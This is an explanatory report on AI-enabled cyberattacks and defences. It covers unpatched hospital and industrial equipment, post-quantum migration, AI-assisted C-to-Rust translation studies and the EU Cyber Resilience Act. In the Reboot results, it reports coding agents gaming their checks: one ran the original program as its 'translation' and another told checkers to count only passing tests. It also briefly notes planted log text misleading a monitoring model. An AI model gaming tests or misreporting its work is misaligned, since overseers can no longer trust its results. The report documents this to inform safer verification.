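These figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a clear change in 2026. Defenders may be keeping up with the growing number of flaws found, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale in ways that the records capture.

Ezra and Zhang report that on 31 August a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used in schools and offices. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The full campaign began the next morning and compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. A school that installed every update within two weeks could still have been compromised.

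Most organisations are slow to install fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. They also cite older research showing that fixes for software on office computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Automatic updates help somewhat. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the fix after 27 days with silent updates, compared with 41 days with manual ones.

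Operation Patchlight's average of 491 days for hospital equipment dates from August 2025 or earlier. It seems to come from the health research agency ARPA-H, whose officials quoted it that month at the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. It isn't clear when the count starts or how the average accounts for machines that never get a fix. The figure suggests that hospitals often take more than a year to install fixes, but I would not rely heavily on the exact number.

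### Why pumps, turbines and scanners go unpatched

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Much of their equipment is operational technology, which owners expect to keep for decades. A turbine controller may run for 20 or 30 years, long after its operating system stops getting updates.

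Owners also can't freely change this equipment. The manufacturer of an infusion pump has tested one combination of hardware and software, and a hospital that alters it can no longer be sure that the pump gives the right dose. The US Food and Drug Administration says manufacturers usually don't need its approval for changes that only improve security. But the manufacturer still has to test the update, and the hospital has to wait for it.

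The operator then has to stop the machine to install the fix. Suppose a power plant shuts down for maintenance every 18 months, and each fix needs three months of testing first. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits nine months on average for the next shutdown, so the whole process takes about a year. In the earlier race between defender and thief, a fix that slow left the thief a 93% chance of winning, even when the defender had a six-month head start.

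If the manufacturer has gone out of business, a fix may never come. The source code may be lost, and some devices accept only updates signed by their manufacturer. AI models that can analyze compiled programs without the source code might eventually help owners repair such equipment. But about 40% of the best models' patches failed the fuller checks in recent tests, so few hospitals should want to try this on a pump.

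In May 2017, the WannaCry worm attacked a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier. It used an exploit that the NSA had reportedly developed and somebody had stolen and published. The worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The auditors also found that better-managed firewalls would have protected the hospitals whether or not they had installed the fix.

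### Protection without a patch

A hospital that can't update its X-ray viewer can put it on a separate part of the network, where a firewall accepts connections only from the scanner and the image archive. It can also remove email and web browsing from the viewer's computer and require two-factor login for the manufacturer's remote maintenance. An intruder elsewhere on the hospital's network would then have to break into the scanner or the archive before reaching the viewer.

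This would not stop a malicious X-ray that arrived through the archive. But once the flaw is known, the hospital can place a filter in front of the viewer that rejects any image whose width times height exceeds 4,294,967,295. No ordinary X-ray is that large, so the filter blocks the attack but lets ordinary X-rays through, and the viewer doesn't have to be changed. The filter does not protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

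Little evidence shows how well such measures work. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and rated the evidence for isolating unpatchable systems as weak, because it consists of official advice and nobody has measured the outcome. They rated the evidence for dividing software into compartments as moderate. After Chrome began keeping websites in separate processes, reports of attacks that crossed from one site to another fell from nine to two in six months. None of the evidence comes from tests against AI attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest network is a reason for some caution about relying on these measures, though nobody was responding to alarms in that test.

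AI could help by removing code that a system doesn't need. In OpenSSH, a remote-login program, one company used a model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before they log in. AI could also watch networks that have no security staff, but the early results that Lbath and colleagues collected are mixed. One vendor reported that 80% of its system's alerts over 120 days were correct. In another test, a model missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from real attacks, and in a third, text planted in the logs misled the model.

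Falling back to manual operation works no matter which AI model the attacker has. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the grid operators' control systems. Staff drove to the substations and switched the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A hospital's equivalent might be a separate backup viewer and staff who have practised working on paper. Manual operation only works if the equipment still has manual controls and somebody remembers how to use them.

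### How many break-ins use software flaws

The hackers in Ukraine got in with deceptive emails and stolen passwords, so repairing flaws in code would not have kept them out. Verizon and Mandiant publish annual statistics on how intruders first get in. Their 2025 reports mostly cover attacks from 2024.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaws | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 22% | 16% |
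| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, and Verizon combines data from many organisations, so some difference is expected. By either count, code with no exploitable flaws would have blocked the initial entry in between a fifth and a third of these intrusions, though some of those attackers would then have tried phishing.

The figures may understate how much hardening could help against a stolen frontier model. They date from before models could find flaws in bulk, and the share of attacks that use exploits should rise as exploits become easier to develop. Intruders who get in with a password also often need to exploit a flaw later to gain control of a machine or reach a more valuable one.

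State hackers use software flaws and passwords together to break into networks. In February 2024, American and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group working for the Chinese state, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks in the United States. The group had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis.

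Volt Typhoon typically got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and other devices connected to the internet. Some of these flaws were zero-days, but many were publicly known. The group then collected administrators' passwords and moved through networks using valid accounts and tools built into Windows, so it needed little malicious software that a scanner might catch. It hid where its connections came from by sending them through hundreds of hijacked home and office routers, many of them too old to get security updates.

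Installing known fixes would have closed some of these entry points. A stolen frontier model could help such a group find new flaws to use instead, which hardening is meant to make difficult. Once the group had valid passwords, though, two-factor login and someone investigating administrator logins at odd hours would have helped much more than better code.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

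Some weaknesses can't be fixed by correcting a mistake in a program. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a device check that an update comes from its manufacturer. It depends on mathematical problems that are believed to be too hard to solve. If somebody finds an easier way to solve them, programs that rely on it become insecure even if they contain no mistakes, and everyone has to switch to cryptography based on different mathematics.

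On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

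They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Cloudflare had been briefed, and its head, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families, is affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him alongside British officials who confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat. Prince's advice is sensible for planning, but it doesn't establish that either family is broken.

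Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for converting their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) had told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that those systems already faced a 1 January deadline under existing rules. Eight large technology companies backed the government's call on the day it was made, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but gave no date of their own.

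An AI company can switch the servers it controls to new algorithms. A hospital first has to find out which of its machines use the old ones, then wait for each manufacturer to provide a fix. The NSA warns that the algorithms a device uses to check its own basic software can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so some equipment will need new hardware. Those checks also protect ordinary updates. An attacker who could forge a manufacturer's signature could send a pump a malicious update that the pump would accept.

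Converting later also doesn't protect data that attackers have already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can decrypt it, and a patient's records stay sensitive for life.

A thief who stole one of the unreleased models might be able to repeat the discoveries. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, secrecy and tighter model security can delay an attack, but hospitals will still have to replace the equipment they can't convert.

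## Moving critical code to memory-safe languages with AI

A hospital that needs a year to install an update gains most from one that removes many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language removes one large class of flaw, because the language guarantees that the program can't read or write memory it isn't allowed to access. Rewriting old code used to take expert programmers years, so hardly anyone did it. In 2026, AI models rewrote programs of several hundred thousand lines in days or weeks.

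### How a memory flaw works

Programmers wrote most operating systems, and many of the libraries everyone depends on, in C or its descendant C++. In C, the programmer asks for a block of memory, uses it and gives it back. The flaw in the invented image library wrote past the end of such a block. Another common mistake is to use a block after giving it back:

    char *name = malloc(6);
    strcpy(name, "Smith");
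    free(name);
    printf("%s", name);

The first line reserves six bytes and stores their address in `name`, which makes `name` a pointer. The second copies "Smith" and an end marker into those bytes. The third frees the bytes, and the fourth prints whatever is at the same address.

A C compiler will build this program, perhaps with a warning, and the program may even print "Smith". In real software, thousands of lines can separate the last two steps, and in between, another part of the program may reuse the six bytes. If it fills them with text from an attacker's file, the attacker controls what the program reads through `name`. If the old block held the address of the code to run next, the attacker may be able to take over the program.

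### How Rust prevents it

Rust is the most widely used language that offers memory safety at about the speed of C. Every value in Rust has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner is finished with it. Ownership can also move:

    let name = String::from("Smith");
    drop(name);
    println!("{name}");

Here `drop` takes ownership of the text and frees it. The compiler rejects the program because the last line uses a value that `name` no longer owns.

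Code can also borrow a value through a reference. No reference may outlast the value it refers to. In addition, a value can have either any number of references that only read it or a single one that can change it, but not both at once. This example breaks the second rule:

    let mut widths = vec![512, 1024];
    let first = &widths[0];
    widths.push(2048);
    println!("{first}");

Adding a third number may require a bigger block of memory. The program would then copy the list to a new block and free the old one, leaving `first` pointing at freed memory. C++ allows the equivalent code, but Rust rejects this code because `push` changes the list while `first` is still borrowing from it.

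These rules don't cover writing past the end of a block, since the compiler often can't know how large a number will be when the program runs. Rust programs therefore check each position as they run and stop if it is out of range. In a Rust version of the image library, the multiplication could still roll over to 65,536, because released programs don't check for that by default. But the first write beyond the block would crash the X-ray viewer instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. A crash can be a serious problem in a hospital, but it is much better than letting an attacker into the system.

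### What "unsafe" code leaves open

Some tasks need operations the compiler can't check, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware. Programmers put this code in blocks marked "unsafe" and are responsible for checking it. The marking shows reviewers where to look, but a mistake inside one of these blocks can corrupt memory that safe code relies on.

Rust's own standard library contains many such blocks. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that AI agents at Microsoft found memory flaws in the library, some of which entirely safe code could trigger. The compiler can have bugs too. In December, Anthropic published the results of asking Claude to prove that safe Rust code is safe. Claude found dozens of counterexamples, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). One was a five-line program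 with no unsafe code that reads freed memory because of a compiler bug more than seven years old.

An attacker who can only send a program a malicious file gains little from a bug like this, unless the program happens to contain the unusual code that triggers it. The bug would be more useful to someone who contributes code to an open-source project and wants to hide a memory flaw where reviewers believe there can't be one.

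### Where the 70% figure comes from

Supporters of memory-safe languages often cite an estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors had made up about that share of the flaws it fixed each year for more than a decade. In 2020, Google's Chrome team found about the same share among the browser's serious security bugs. For Android, the share was 76% in 2019.

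These are counts of known flaws in a few very large products, written mostly in C and C++. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from IFP, the think tank behind Operation Patchlight, applies the 70% to C and C++ code generally, but other projects can differ a lot. Curl's lead developer, who rejects rewriting it, reports that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities his team had confirmed in 2026 (Stenberg (2026), *Actual curl rewrites in rust*).

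Weighting every flaw equally probably understates how much Rust would help curl. The year's one serious flaw came from using memory that curl had already freed, which is the kind of mistake Rust's ownership rules are designed to catch.

### Android's record

From about 2019, Google moved new Android code to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, the number of memory flaws fell by about 90% from 2019 to 2024.

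According to Vander Stoep, of Google's Android team, memory flaws are about a thousand times rarer per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++. Google had found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines in the older languages. The Rust flaw was in unsafe code, and Google caught it before release. People have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, so the comparison overstates Rust's advantage. But even if Rust's count eventually rose a hundredfold, its rate of flaws per line would still be 50 times lower than that of the older languages.

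Rust did not slow Google's team down. The team rolled back Rust changes a quarter as often as C++ changes, and reviewers spent 25% less time on the Rust changes.

Translating old code into Rust is worth more now than when Google chose to leave its old code alone. Google had a good reason for that choice. Most flaws are in recent code, because people find and fix the older ones over the years, which favors writing new code in Rust over translating old code. But this reasoning assumes that the remaining old flaws are hard to find. In 2026, AI searches began finding serious flaws more than ten years old at several times the previous rate, mostly in Linux, and someone with a stolen frontier model could search the same code.

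### From C to Rust

The oldest way to translate a program is by fixed rules. A tool called C2Rust converts C to Rust line by line, turning every C pointer into a raw pointer, which only unsafe code may follow. The output runs like the original and has the same memory flaws. Later tools turn some of the raw pointers into safe references, but they handle only the patterns their designers anticipated. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user study of two of these later tools, which found that the vast majority of references to data were still raw pointers afterwards.

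An AI model can infer what the C code is for and write Rust that does the same job differently, for example by replacing a pointer that steps through memory with a loop over a list. This produces much safer code but can change what the program does, so someone has to check that the old and new versions behave alike.

Running the program's existing tests on both versions is a start. Differential fuzzing goes further by running both on huge numbers of generated inputs and comparing the results. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in proofs about software, tried this on a piece of the Linux kernel with a known memory flaw. The C code counts items to decide how much memory to reserve, then reads the items into that memory, and the flaw came from a mismatch between the two steps. Its engineers copied both steps exactly. Simplifying the code to always reserve enough memory would have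 removed the flaw from their copy, so the comparison could not have detected it. They then wrote the same logic in safe Rust, documented every departure from the C, and fed identical inputs to both.

The Rust version should behave differently from the C version on inputs that make the C version corrupt memory. Researchers sometimes discard these inputs when comparing the two. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counted an input only if the C program didn't crash and gave the same output twice. That makes sense for a fair comparison, but the discarded inputs are the sort an attacker would send, so somebody has to decide separately what the Rust program should do with them.

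### Why shared pointers make translation hard

C lets any number of pointers refer to the same memory, which programmers call aliasing. This function adds one number to another twice:

    void add_twice(int *a, int *b) {
        *a += *b;
        *a += *b;
    }

If `a` and `b` point to two separate 3s, the number at `a` ends up as 9. If they point to the same 3, the first addition makes it 6 and the second makes it 12.

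A natural Rust version would take one reference that can change `a` and one that can read `b`. Rust won't let both refer to the same number, so any call where they do will fail to compile. The translator could pass a copy of `b`, but the answer would then be 9 instead of the C program's 12. It could keep the raw pointers, which would leave the code unsafe. Or it could check every call to the function and reorganise the program so that none of them needs the alias.

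Larger programs have aliases everywhere. In a doubly linked list, each item points to both the next and the previous one, so most items have two pointers to them and the program may change an item through either. C code also doesn't record which part of a program is responsible for freeing a block of memory, while Rust code must. A programming-language researcher who blogs at kirancodes.me calls C-to-Rust translation a "fundamentally ill-formed" problem. That seems too strong for small programs, but it is a fair warning about tools that translate one function at a time.

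### Results from 2026

ENCRUST starts from the working Rust code that C2Rust produces and has a model replace one function at a time with a safer version. If the new function doesn't compile or fails a test, the system restores the old one. An AI agent then works on problems that involve several files. Sim and colleagues tried ENCRUST on 15 programs, and every translation passed all its tests. The number of unsafe lines fell by 37.8%, to about 86,000. The image program OptiPNG, by far the largest, lost only a quarter of its unsafe lines.

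The code passed every test, but the tests ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions, so nobody checked how the other three-fifths behave. However, Sim and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models should do better.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues aimed to eliminate unsafe code. Their system, Reboot, translates interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters often handle code from strangers, so memory flaws in them are dangerous. To translate a JavaScript interpreter called mujs, Reboot first stripped the C program down until it could only print text. It translated that version, then restored features such as loops and regular expressions in stages, testing each time. Reboot translated six interpreters with no unsafe blocks, for $460 to $1,780 each. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and needed at most 11 short instructions from a person.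 For most of the translations, the typical slowdown compared with the original was about 30% to 50%.

All six passed the tests that Reboot had been working with, but each passed between 62% and 92% of new tests. A hospital couldn't use a library that got more than a tenth of its cases wrong, though some of the failures were probably in obscure features.

The agents also sometimes cheated. In a trial without the gradual approach, one agent avoided translating the largest interpreter by having its "translation" run the original C program. The system caught this without human help. On a second attempt, the agent in charge told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed. This got past the system's checks, and the same thing happened when the system automatically reran the work to double-check it. An unattended project to translate thousands of libraries would need checks that agents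 can't alter.

C++ is harder to translate than C because more of what a program does is implicit. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write down what the old program must do before it designs the new one. On seven projects, this system passed 91.9% of the tests, compared with 69.5% for an ordinary coding agent using the same model without this step.

| System | What it translated | Model | Tests passed | Unsafe code left |
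| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENCRUST | 15 C programs, 197,706 lines in total | GPT-4o | 100% | 62% of the unsafe lines in C2Rust's version |
| Reboot | Six C interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% of known tests, 62% to 92% of new ones | None |
| Req2Rust | Seven C++ projects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.9% | Some |

### Google's giflib

The real project closest to the invented image library is giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* explains that the company's security team used AI to rewrite giflib in Rust to reduce the risk from memory flaws. The team automated the migration and used differential fuzzing to compare the two versions, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). The Rust library stayed compatible and ran as fast as the old one, but people still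 had to oversee the AI's translations.

Giflib is a good candidate for translation. It reads files from strangers, so its memory flaws matter. It is small, and the GIF format has not changed since 1989, so the translators don't have to keep up with new features. Its results are also easy to compare, because both versions should produce the same pixels from the same file. Many libraries that read images, fonts or compressed files are similar. Programs like curl, which connect to thousands of different servers, are much harder to compare this way.

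### What large ports cost

The largest ports of 2026 show how fast and cheap AI translation has become, but two of the best known didn't start from C. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, was written in Zig, a newer language that also leaves memory management to the programmer. GitHub's Copilot runtime, which runs its coding agents, was written in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so that port provides no evidence about removing memory flaws.

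| Program | Original language | Size | Time | Cost of running the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| curl, an outsider's rewrite | C | 185,000 lines, which became 340,000 | Just over three weeks | $8,600 |
| Bun | Zig | 535,496 lines, which became about 780,000 | 11 days | $165,000 |
| Copilot runtime | TypeScript | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 |

Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, ran about 64 copies of Claude at a time to port Bun to Rust. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust and two others looked for mistakes. Sumner estimates on Bun's website that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. Anthropic employs him and used an early version of its own Fable 5 for the port, so it had a strong interest in the project's success. But it also took a risk on the result by shipping the Rust version inside its coding product, Claude Code,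 in June.

The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check also did some necessary work. Zig always ran the check, but Rust leaves the equivalent out of released programs, so the work was done in test builds and skipped in releases. In another case, a placeholder number left over from the port allowed an old mistake to be triggered, and Bun tried to use memory past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program, whereas the old version on Mac or Linux would have kept running and corrupted memory.

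About 4% of Bun's Rust code is still unsafe, mostly single lines that connect to C or C++ libraries. Since the port, automatic fuzzing of its parsers has led to around 15 more proposed fixes.

In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely attributes the rewrite's speed to a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, a thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked unchanged on the new version. A neglected C library usually has none of these advantages. The eight libraries in one of ENCRUST's two test sets came with no tests, so the researchers had to generate them.

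GitHub moved more gradually, replacing the Copilot runtime piece by piece in 128 sets of changes while it kept releasing new versions, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. Toub did most of the work, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that teammates also built parts of it and reviewed the changes, and that no person read all 800,000 lines.

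Developers can supervise the AI more closely when translating smaller pieces of code. According to a post quoted by Willison (2026), the Ladybird browser project moved parts of its JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The developer directed the AI with hundreds of small instructions and required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

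### Why curl's maintainer doesn't want a rewrite

Stenberg is unimpressed by the two Rust versions of curl that outsiders published in 2026. He thinks the agents could write them only because curl already had decades of documentation and thousands of tests, which made a perfect specification. In the roughly three weeks one rewrite took, his team fixed more than 200 bugs in the real curl, including a few vulnerabilities, and the rewrite had none of those fixes.

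Stenberg acknowledges that agents could translate each fix as it arrives, which would probably cost little at about 11 changes a day. But someone would have to check the translations, answer users and keep the library compatible for years. He thinks an alternative can prove itself only over decades. This argument is persuasive for curl, which has an active team and few serious flaws, but weaker for a library whose only maintainer has lost interest. For such a library, the alternative to a new Rust version may be no maintenance at all.

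### The Great Refactor

IFP proposes translating 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. Government and industry would provide about $100 million over five years to fund a new non-profit with a single technical goal and a limited life. The non-profit would choose widely used libraries that have few security resources but enough tests to check a translation. It would translate them, have experts review the results, and help maintainers and Linux distributors switch.

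The budget comes to $1 a line, which looks like enough to run the models. At the outsider's rate for curl, 100 million lines would cost about $4.6 million, and at Bun's rate about $31 million.

Staff time is the tighter limit. IFP allots about 70% of the budget to expert staff. At a hypothetical $300,000 per person per year, $70 million pays for about 233 years of work. If these people did nothing but review code, each would have to review about 1,700 lines every working day. Nobody can check security-critical code carefully at that speed, so most of the checking would have to be automated.

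IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited one costs $4.8 million and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Each flaw prevented therefore saves:

    0.5% × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

Dividing $2 billion by $27,000 gives about 74,000 memory flaws, or 740 per million lines. If those are 70% of the total, the code would have about 106,000 flaws of all kinds.

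Google's figure of about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of its older C and C++ code gives this some support. But that figure includes flaws Google has already fixed, and translating code has no benefit for those. The benefit depends on how many flaws remain and how many new ones programmers would otherwise add.

Data from curl suggest a lower estimate. A year of intense AI searching of curl's 185,000 lines found 14 flaws that Rust would probably have prevented, or about 76 per million lines. At that rate, 100 million lines would have about 7,600 such flaws, and preventing them would save roughly $200 million, a tenth of what IFP claims. Neglected libraries probably have more flaws per line than curl, and new flaws would be added over a longer period. The project would pay for itself if it prevented about 3,700 flaws, half the number that curl's rate implies.

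The cost of attacks is even less certain. About $1.8 billion of the $2 billion comes from only 370 exploited flaws, an average of $4.8 million each. That average is reasonable for a break-in at one company, but a flaw in a popular library can affect thousands of companies. IFP puts the damage from the Heartbleed flaw and the WannaCry attack in the billions each, and preventing one such disaster would justify the whole budget. The savings could also be smaller than estimated. IFP accepts that attackers would shift to other methods, and a victim saves nothing if an attacker who can't find a memory flaw uses a stolen password or a logic flaw instead.

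Attackers exploit few known flaws partly because writing a reliable exploit takes time and skill. If a stolen frontier model made that work quick and easy, the 0.5% would probably rise, and preventing each memory flaw would be worth more. The model would also find more of the logic flaws that Rust doesn't prevent.

Sixteen months after IFP published the plan, nobody appears to have funded it. The nearest government effort is TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), which DARPA announced in 2024. TRACTOR funds research into translation methods that use both AI and older techniques, but it is not designed to get translated libraries into use, as IFP's plan was.

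### New flaws in safer code

AI searches are also finding many problems in Rust code. A post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) described an AI search that had produced 63 confirmed security findings by August, including two in the Rust code that Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, uses to process images. Developers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of them. Some of the flaws only let an attacker crash a program.

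Switching to a memory-safe language can introduce other kinds of bugs. In an early example, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced many basic command-line tools with ones written in Rust in its October 2025 release. People had written the Rust versions over several years without relying on AI translation. Within weeks, a missing feature in the new date command stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically, which delayed security updates they needed. The new version of sudo, which lets users run commands as an administrator, could show part of a password on the screen if someone started typing it and then waited too long. Neither bug involved memory, and the old tools had handled both situations correctly.

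Logic mistakes of this kind are a reason to translate carefully, and perhaps also to prove important properties of the new code. Rust is still beneficial for code that reads files from strangers, where one memory flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

### Who would use the new libraries

A company like Google can install its own Rust library across its products, but most open-source libraries depend on volunteers who may not know Rust and can't take responsibility for code they can't read. IFP suggests involving maintainers early and giving them AI tools and documentation. If they still refuse the translation, it becomes a competing project that somebody has to maintain and persuade users to adopt.

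Distributors can switch to the new library without the maintainer's help if it accepts the same calls as the old one. This would protect programs that use the distributor's copy. The X-ray viewer has its own copy, so it would keep the old code until its manufacturer updated it and the hospital installed the update.

A rewrite has an advantage over a patch during that delay, because attackers can use a four-line patch to locate the flaw but learn much less about any particular flaw from a new version of the whole library. However, the old C code stays public, and anyone with a capable model can search it for flaws that are still exploitable on every machine that hasn't switched to the new library.

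## Secure-by-design rules and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A safer library protects an installed product only after the product's manufacturer adds the library and ships an update. Volunteers can't make manufacturers do that, but governments can. Under a policy called "secure by design", software makers take over much of the security work their customers do now. For example, a hospital no longer has to change a default password or pay for security updates, because the manufacturer doesn't ship default passwords and provides updates free. The policy responds to Anderson's observation that the people who could protect a system often don't suffer when it fails. The United States has mostly asked companies to accept these duties, while the European Union has made them law.

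### The American pledge

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published its secure-by-design principles in April 2023 with agencies from allied countries. In May 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's voluntary secure-by-design pledge, and the number later passed 300. Each company promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multifactor login, fewer default passwords, fewer flaws of at least one type, and better logs for customers investigating a break-in.

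The companies chose how to measure their own progress, and the pledge didn't provide for an audit. Amazon's cloud business reported that customers had turned on multifactor login for more than 750,000 main administrator accounts between April and October 2024. That is an improvement, but months before the pledge existed, Amazon had already announced that it would require multifactor login. Ivanti, which makes remote-access software, also signed at the launch. Eight months later, attackers were exploiting a stack overflow in one of its products, the sort of flaw the pledge was meant to make rarer.

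CISA also pushed for memory safety through non-binding guidance. In December 2023, it and its partners asked software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages. In a later list of bad practices, it gave makers of products for critical infrastructure until 1 January 2026 to publish such plans.

Federal purchasing rules were stronger, because the government could refuse to buy. In 2022, after the SolarWinds attack, the White House told agencies to use only software whose makers had signed a statement that they followed secure development practices. President Biden's order of January 2025 would have made suppliers send evidence for CISA to check, but President Trump removed that provision in June 2025. In January 2026 his budget office withdrew the general requirement for signed statements, arguing that the process was burdensome and put compliance ahead of security. Each agency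 was left to decide what to ask for. By then the two officials leading the secure-by-design programme had left CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

### Which products the European law covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost all hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027.

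The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, such as infusion pumps and some X-ray viewers, because they have their own EU rules, which include security requirements. It does cover a hospital's routers, firewalls and operating systems. The Act also excludes cars, certified aircraft equipment, identical spare parts and products made only for defence. It covers a cloud service only if a product needs the service to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it.

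The Act sorts products into classes, which determine who checks them before sale.

| Class | Examples | Who checks that the product complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Games, connected lamps | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers | The manufacturer if it fully follows recognised standards, otherwise an independent body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs several operating systems on one machine | An independent body |
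| Critical | Smartcards, gateways for smart meters | A certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

A product doesn't move into a higher class just because it contains a component from that class. A connected fridge, for example, contains an operating system but is still an ordinary product.

### What manufacturers will have to do

From December 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of each product and design it accordingly. They must ship it with secure default settings, minimise the ways attackers can get in and limit the damage if they do. Where it suits the product, security updates should install automatically unless the user opts out.

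A product must also have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on sale. The Act defines a flaw as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, but it doesn't define who must know about a flaw for it to count as known. This might tempt a manufacturer not to look for flaws, but the Act also requires manufacturers to identify and document them and to run "effective and regular tests". If anyone can search a product for flaws with a capable open-weight model, a manufacturer that never did so would struggle to call its tests effective.

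After the sale, manufacturers must fix flaws "without delay" and normally provide the updates free. They must ship security fixes separately from new features where that is technically feasible. This should help organisations that test every change, since a small fix takes less testing than a new version.

These duties last for a support period that should match how long people will use the product. The minimum is five years, unless people will use it for less time. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. For a factory controller that runs for 20 years, the general rule implies support for much longer than five years, but the manufacturer may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long its suppliers support key components.

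Each manufacturer must keep a machine-readable list of its product's components, known as a software bill of materials. The list only has to include the components that the product uses directly. If a router uses a library that uses the hypothetical image library, the image library might be missing from the list. The manufacturer also doesn't have to share the list with customers, so a hospital may be unable to find out which of its machines contain a flawed library.

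A company that breaks the Act's main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product. They can act against a product that complies with the Act if it poses a significant security risk and endangers, for example, people's health or an essential service. This power could be useful if a new AI model suddenly made a compliant product easy to attack.

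### Reporting duties since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, one part of the Act has required manufacturers to report both vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A break-in to the system that sends out a product's updates, as in the SolarWinds attack, would be a severe incident.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
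| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of it | Within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers send these reports through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Manufacturers must also warn affected users.

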